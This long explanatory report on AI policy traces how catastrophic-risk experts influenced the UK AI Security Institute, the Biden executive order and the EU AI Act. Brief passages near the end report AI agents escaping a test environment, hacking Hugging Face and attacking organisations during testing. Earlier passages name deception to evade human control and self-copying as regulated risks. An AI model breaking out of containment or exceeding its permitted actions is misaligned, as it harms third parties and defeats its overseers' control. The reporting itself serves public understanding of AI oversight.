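Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI promised to write and follow safety frameworks, documents that set out what level of risk a developer would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but they were modelled on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so they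 required more change from the other signatories than from those three. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and no government could punish a company for breaking its promises. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the governments' declaration in Seoul.

### Labour's promise and its postponement

Labour won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February, Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said he wanted a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their test results, as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* recounts. The code would have legally required part of what companies were giving the institute voluntarily.

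The King's Speech, which sets out a British government's planned laws, came two weeks after the election. The new government promised to seek "the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, ThePrint reported, but did not commit to a bill in that session. Bird & Bird found no details of the legislation in the briefing notes either. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment, especially from America. Kyle's remarks support this explanation. He said that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that the government should approach them with humility and with the statecraft it normally kept for other countries.

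The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, had promised growth, and asked Clifford to find out how AI could provide it. This was a new task for Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit and been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. His AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 made 50 recommendations, mainly about infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in the public and private sectors, and it also supported the institute's testing. The government accepted almost all of the recommendations. In the preface Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Testing, which under Sunak had been a way to learn enough to write good laws, was becoming the policy itself.

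In February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues think the new name may have been meant to please the Trump administration, and they report that the institute's basic objectives did not change. That is true of its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the government also announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, and bias had been one of its subjects in 2023. The ethics researchers therefore lost more from the change than the catastrophic-risk experts, whose concerns were easier to describe as national security.

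Starmer's government never introduced the bill, and its King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included 37 bills but none on AI. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) called the omission notable. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans for any further AI regulation. One of the 37 bills would let businesses test AI products while existing rules are temporarily relaxed.

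### Where the institute and the law stand in late 2026

That summer, AI agents at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in one of the institute's own tests did things their operators had not intended. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September. On 12 October, by then attending cabinet, he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day were more tentative. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill already under way, to protect hospitals and utilities from risks including loss of control. They would also look at how companies might report serious incidents and near misses. Neither step would require a company to show its models to the institute.

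*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the AI Security Institute as a centre of expertise but lists ten gaps in British law. The government has no statutory right to examine a model before release, cannot require a company to report an incident, and cannot stop a deployment. Three years after Bletchley, the institute still depended on the companies' cooperation. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as on a "delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while calls for regulation grow louder.

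The institute did have the prime minister's attention. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by November, and on the 30th he told the committee of MPs who chair other committees that he had just received a letter from the institute. One of its two signatories, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the passage Burnham read out, in which the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned that present safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham responded that humans must always keep control of AI and that he planned to seek an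 international agreement through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Sunak had reacted to the warnings of 2023 in much the same way, pursuing diplomacy first and leaving domestic law for later.

### What if Sunak had not been interested?

Without Sunak, the taskforce would probably still have existed, because the £100 million came before he met the executives. But it would more likely have stayed what it was in April 2023, a body for buying and spreading AI, perhaps with a few safety researchers. Rajkumar was already in the department, and a technology secretary could have hired more people like him. It is hard to imagine, though, Hogarth building a team in eleven weeks without a prime minister behind him, or three chief executives promising a junior minister early access.

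A rough comparison with the United States suggests that Sunak's interest gained Britain about a year. Altman and Amodei visited the White House, along with the heads of Google and Microsoft, three weeks before they went to Downing Street, and the American government had far more power over their companies. But it announced its own safety institute only at the time of the Bletchley summit, and that institute did not sign testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, more than a year after Sunak received his promise. Without his interest, the summit probably would not have happened, since the Lords' 2018 proposal had led nowhere under three previous prime ministers.

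Leading the world on AI safety suited Sunak, who had said that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He had connections in Silicon Valley, a weak economy and a country looking for a role outside the European Union. But all of this was equally true in March and April 2023, when his government was calling rules premature and paying for AI adoption. The new elements were the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the company heads' agreement that the danger was real. Most likely, the warnings gave an ambitious prime minister an issue to lead on, and the experts he then hired decided what the institute would test for.

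Sunak's interest matters much less for binding rules, which he did not want yet. Starmer promised them, won a large majority and governed for nearly two years without introducing a bill. A prime minister who sided with the experts on regulation in 2023 might therefore well have faced the same fear of driving the companies away.

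## How did catastrophic-risk experts enter the US government under Biden?

Catastrophic-risk experts entered the US government separately over several years, unlike in Britain, where they entered together through a single body backed by the prime minister. Some held White House posts well before ChatGPT was released.

Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to show how he brought in a CSET colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, to help with AI policy. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities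 and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist who shared many of Matheny's concerns, also worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner reports that some people see a conflict of interest, but it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

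Buchanan's best-known work in the White House was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He and Matheny had therefore gained official posts as specialists in technology and national security, when few politicians were worried about losing control of AI. This counts against the prediction that experts gain access to government after a shock, at least in Washington. After ChatGPT's release, though, the same people and organisations could get policymakers to consider proposals about the most capable models.

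### Fellows in Congress

Congress has few staff who understand AI, so outside organisations pay for fellows to provide that expertise. The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to start in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

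Many of the Horizon fellows had influential jobs. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing in May, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two of the congressional committees that mattered most for AI.

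Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the programme had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. These answers are slightly at odds with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

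The senators' offices played down the fellows' importance. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided his own policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's plan to require AI companies to get a licence.

The salaries and placements are documented, but any effect on legislation is an inference. Blumenthal's licensing plan, which Congress did not pass, has a simpler explanation than his fellow's influence, since Altman had publicly recommended licences to the senator's subcommittee.

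Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought the arrangement was a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would entrench those two companies. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare the small ones. Anthropic's position complicates Raji's concern, because its co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that he opposed licensing, which looked to him like "picking winners".

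### The Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023 Schumer held a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators questioned company heads and researchers. The September meeting was closed to the press and the public, but Politico found photographs of at least two Horizon fellows there. Senators also heard from critics of the experts. Raji attended the September meeting, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023) records that earlier that year, on 8 March, Matheny testified beside Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who both work on rights.

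According to a hostile opinion article in The Daily Beast, Schumer opened the December forum with the prospect of AI doom and asked guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. One guest was Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for especially pessimistic views about advanced AI. Schumer, the Senate's most powerful member, was now using the experts' vocabulary, but the forums led to no law on frontier models before Biden's term ended.

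Raji's explanation for the experts' success is close to Cross's point about cohesion. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she told Politico. Civil rights groups held their own Capitol Hill briefing that September, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but Raji thought their loose alliance had far less money and coordination.

### RAND and the drafting of the order

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, the research organisation whose strategists had helped to shape nuclear arms control. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That April, Alstott, who had also moved to RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, another group of donor-funded policy organisations. He said he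 had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico, and said that the draft had not been final and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

RAND then helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. How much it helped is disputed. The main public claims are in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses RAND of supporting censorship. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help and that a RAND spokesperson had described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. He also cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, on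 safety and security.

Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate. He was referring to Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony dated 19 September, less than six weeks before the order. Alstott wanted the owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the government, and the order required this. He also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for rules on frontier models, and the order used the same number.

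But on two other points the White House adopted much weaker measures. Alstott wanted a requirement that developers protect their models from theft, but the order required them only to report what protection they had. He also wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and unsafe models to be held back. The order required companies to report the results of their own tests, and Section 4.2, which set out their duties, gave no official the power to stop a release.

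RAND probably shaped the details of Section 4, given the overlap and its admitted help. But the White House might have included a reporting requirement without RAND, and the threshold may not have been RAND's idea. The gaps may have legal as well as political causes, because a president cannot create a licensing system by executive order unless a statute allows it.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

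The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose the duty on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception, which was one of the experts' most distinctive fears.

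Companies had to tell the government about three things:

- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the process from attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how the company kept them safe
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about the results

Until the government wrote guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run relating to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, or the model's ability to copy itself.

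The commerce secretary was to define which models the duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Alstott testified that this was several times more than any earlier AI system had used, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a specialised biological model can presumably be dangerous at a much smaller size.

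Owners also had to report any computing cluster that had fast enough internal connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though in practice clusters train models well below their theoretical maximum speed. The order also directed the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks for these rules, instead of the Defense Production Act.

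### The rest of the order

Safety and security was the first of the order's eight principles. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. The civil rights passage built on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the *Blueprint*, told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction".

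The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. The labour secretary had to consult unions and workers and publish principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. The order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers against unfair competition in AI, and it told agencies to look for ways to help small businesses. Researchers and campaigners on discrimination, labour and monopoly had been pressing such concerns for years, and the catastrophic-risk experts can take little credit for these provisions.

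The experts got the provision that bound AI developers most directly, though the text also kept the other groups' concerns. Section 4.2 required companies to hand over information, while many of the clauses on rights, work and competition directed agencies to study a problem, write guidance or consider using powers they already had. This was partly because civil rights and competition officials already had laws to enforce, while no such law existed for frontier models.

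### An institute inside a standards agency

The order gave many of the technical tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In November 2023 the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to help carry out these tasks. Three months later the Commerce Department announced that its secretary, Gina Raimondo, had chosen Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer.

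Raimondo's choice of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety caused more trouble. Christiano had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR's work on testing models began. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed the hiring. The report relied on at least two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not commented when it appeared.

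Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the tasks the order had set, including those on weapons. He also sympathised with the staff, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. Some members of Congress were suspicious of the network too. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties had complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without announcing a competition, and RAND was a possible recipient.

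Raimondo appointed Christiano in April. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* says he would design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. It also named Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, to lead the institute's work with civil society. Christiano's appointment put one of the experts in charge of the American government's tests, the kind of post Haas thinks makes influence last.

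The institute needed access to the companies' models to test them. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let it examine major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that they were not legally binding. The American testers, like the British ones, so depended on the companies' goodwill, even though the US government had imposed a reporting requirement.

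Biden raised the institute's standing again on 24 October, twelve days before the presidential election, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum, which the executive order had called for, made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024). The institute would also write guidance for developers on managing risks, set benchmarks for testing what models can do, and pass on recommendations for reducing the dangers, according to the R Street Institute. Some of the work was due within 180 days, by late April 2025.

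### Who could reach the institute

Outsiders could formally take part through a research consortium. According to VentureBeat, it was open to any organisation that could contribute expertise, data or models, paid $1,000 a year and signed a research agreement with NIST. The first membership list (NIST, 2024) includes Anthropic, Apple and Apollo Research, as well as Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation.

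Membership did not guarantee that officials would listen closely. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025), an article about "sociotechnical" researchers, uses the consortium as one of its two case studies. These researchers study the social, cultural and economic conditions in which people build and use AI, and many come from the social sciences and humanities. Advisers often tell them to translate their findings into simpler language for officials. The article argues that clear language is not enough, because researchers also need relationships with policymakers and the two groups do not meet on equal terms. It adds that many academics may not know the official routes into policymaking. Three of the four writers work at Data & Society, an institute that promotes this kind of research, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

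Their argument helps explain why the catastrophic-risk experts did better. Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott knew the White House because they had worked there, and Horizon's fellows sat in the offices where staff drafted bills. A sociologist who joined the consortium had neither advantage. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, the consortium's members did not meet in person until December 2024. The administration that had set it up left office a few weeks later.

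Some of these researchers did speak to the institute's leaders. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises a meeting on 13 September 2024 with participants from Data & Society, the National Fair Housing Alliance, several universities and RAND. The participants asked the institute to clarify its mission, address the harms of current AI as well as security risks, and involve anthropologists and other social scientists in its tests. One argued that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on how and where people use the model. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* quotes similar advice from an official advisory committee, which said the institute should treat safety as "an expansive field". The memorandum that followed in October mostly strengthened the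 institute's role in national security.

### What a new president could undo

Congress had passed no law establishing the institute or requiring reports specifically from the developers of frontier models. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting duty, so the next president could withdraw it. He had also told the Commerce Department to create the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements, and the October memorandum was another presidential instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss.

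In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned in a paper that Biden's executive order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted the paper in his letter to Matheny. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is a statute, so it did not depend on Biden, and Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that Trump has also used it to hire AI experts.

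## What did they win in the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union (EU) put its rules for frontier models into a statute, so no new leader could cancel them on taking office. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a final text.

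The Commission's draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it had no natural place in this scheme. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared including such systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

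### Pressure that began before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, had wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems since the first draft. According to *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), the institute warned in 2021 that leaving them out would let "increasingly transformative technologies" escape scrutiny. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, soon added an article on these systems, but it placed few duties on their developers. The institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) covered ten topics and put general-purpose systems first.

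In May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed requiring developers of general-purpose systems to show that these were accurate, robust and secure, and to run a risk management system. Shortly before, the institute had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. The institute presented the French proposal as a victory in its newsletter, but the timing does not prove that it persuaded French officials. There is some outside support from NEWS.am, which, summarising a Politico report, says that most people agreed the institute had been effective in Brussels and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it.

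The institute also had allies with other motives. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* quotes the head of the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies' power, who wanted the Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Mozilla's president agreed and cited Gebru's warning not to be distracted by hype. Ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk experts competed for attention in London and Washington, but in Brussels both wanted the law to cover the companies that build large models.

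The Council settled its position in December 2022. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later. ChatGPT had been released only days earlier, so most of this work preceded the shock. That timing fits poorly with the prediction that access rises after a shock, and better with Cross's point about standing acquired in advance.

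### Parliament's text and the companies' reply

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity still surprised EU legislators. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were steering the bill through Parliament, proposed classing as high-risk systems that write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

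On 14 June Parliament adopted a milder version, Article 28b. Developers of foundation models would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and show the authorities that they had. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that their output came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. Loss of control was not on Parliament's list of risks. The Future of Life Institute wanted more. Its paper for the final negotiations, *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), has sections on outside assessments and a European AI Office.

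Companies had far more meetings with officials than anyone else. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with an academic or research body. Members of Parliament recorded 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry. Judging by these counts alone, the experts should have won almost nothing, but the counts leave out informal contacts and events for assistants, such as the institute's workshop.

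The companies mostly wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. Microsoft asked for the removal of references to independent experts, and Meta sent governments a 134-page table of suggested rewordings. Altman, who had recommended licences to the US Senate in May, said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the threat. In August the US government suggested that outside experts who checked the models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

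### France, Germany and Italy resist

France had wanted to regulate general-purpose systems in 2022, but by the middle of 2023 it had a company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, had 22 employees and was advised by Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. O had said as minister that "we need more regulation", but he now helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

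Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

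Spain, which was negotiating for the governments, had meanwhile made progress on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy turned against it, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes. The three countries' joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* says companies would publish data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* says the commitments would bind companies that signed up to them, but with no sanctions at first.

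All three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than three weeks earlier, but it had placed no legal duty on them.

On 28 November a group of AI specialists on the other side of the debate also sent a letter, telling the German government that the Act would go down in history as a failure if it left out foundation models. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

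The deal removed most of what Parliament had wanted for ordinary foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept heavier duties only for models above a computing threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only GPT-4 then exceeded it. Rights groups therefore lost more than the catastrophic-risk experts, who had always worried most about the few most capable models. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us". The threshold probably made the deal acceptable in Paris and Berlin, because it spared their start-ups for the time being.

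### What the Act requires

The final Act, published in July 2024, covers any AI model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of these general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act sets stricter rules for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order, though a developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its parameter count, dataset size and number of registered users, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel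 of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents, and what it has done about them, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers

Unlike Biden's order, which only required reports, the Act requires companies to reduce the risks and have adequate security. But companies do not need a licence or prior approval to release a model.

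The Act's preamble lists discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, along with help with making weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that do not follow human intentions. Some of these examples could have come from the experts' papers, and *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, describes the concept of systemic risk as influenced by AI safety thinking. Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk is a flexible and uncertain legal category, so the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into law instead of resolving it. That flexibility gives considerable power to whoever interprets the category.

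The threshold also has a weakness, because developers increasingly improve models with computation they use after the main training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this may make it harder for regulators to tell which models matter.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the practical detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply. Independent academics and other specialists began drafting it for the AI Office in autumn 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Rajkumar, had worked for the British government. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal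 governance, with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI as a vice-chair. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the group on transparency and copyright.

People who drafted the Code also worked with people who had campaigned for the Act. During the drafting, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 ways to reduce systemic risks. Risto Uuk had explained general-purpose systems to the parliamentary assistants in 2022, and his co-author Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency and copyright group.

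The list of risks was the part of the safety chapter that changed most. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a list of risks for them to consider. Rights groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the talks. Under the final text of July 2025, companies had to assess the same four risks and also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

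Signatories must write a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and send it to the AI Office. They must also let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already tested or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The companies complained that the Code went further than the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory accused the companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code, and a letter in which the US mission to the EU opposed it. Shortly before the Code's publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, but the Commission refused.

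Mistral then signed the whole Code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it and said the Code created legal uncertainty. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and those that do are not legally presumed to comply with it, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

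### The omnibus and the first enforcement case

By late 2025, European leaders were talking more about competitiveness than about safety. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments to simplify the Act, and the Council and Parliament agreed on a final text in June 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the changes. Rules for AI in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices were delayed until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place, and the AI Office gained new powers over systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

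The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). A further regulation, described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers the technical means by which companies must give evaluators access to a model, access that Britain's institute still has no right to demand.

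The Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, and the Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and ask for measures to reduce the risk. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

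The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists many of the experts as members of the panel, including Bengio, Anderljung, Samwald and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Other members come from outside the experts' network, such as Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. The Commission asked for expertise in areas that included testing models' capabilities and reducing misuse, which helps explain why it chose so many people from one network, as the British taskforce had done.

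The panel soon had an emergency to deal with. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies by the end of that month. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. One topic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found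 the documents insufficient.

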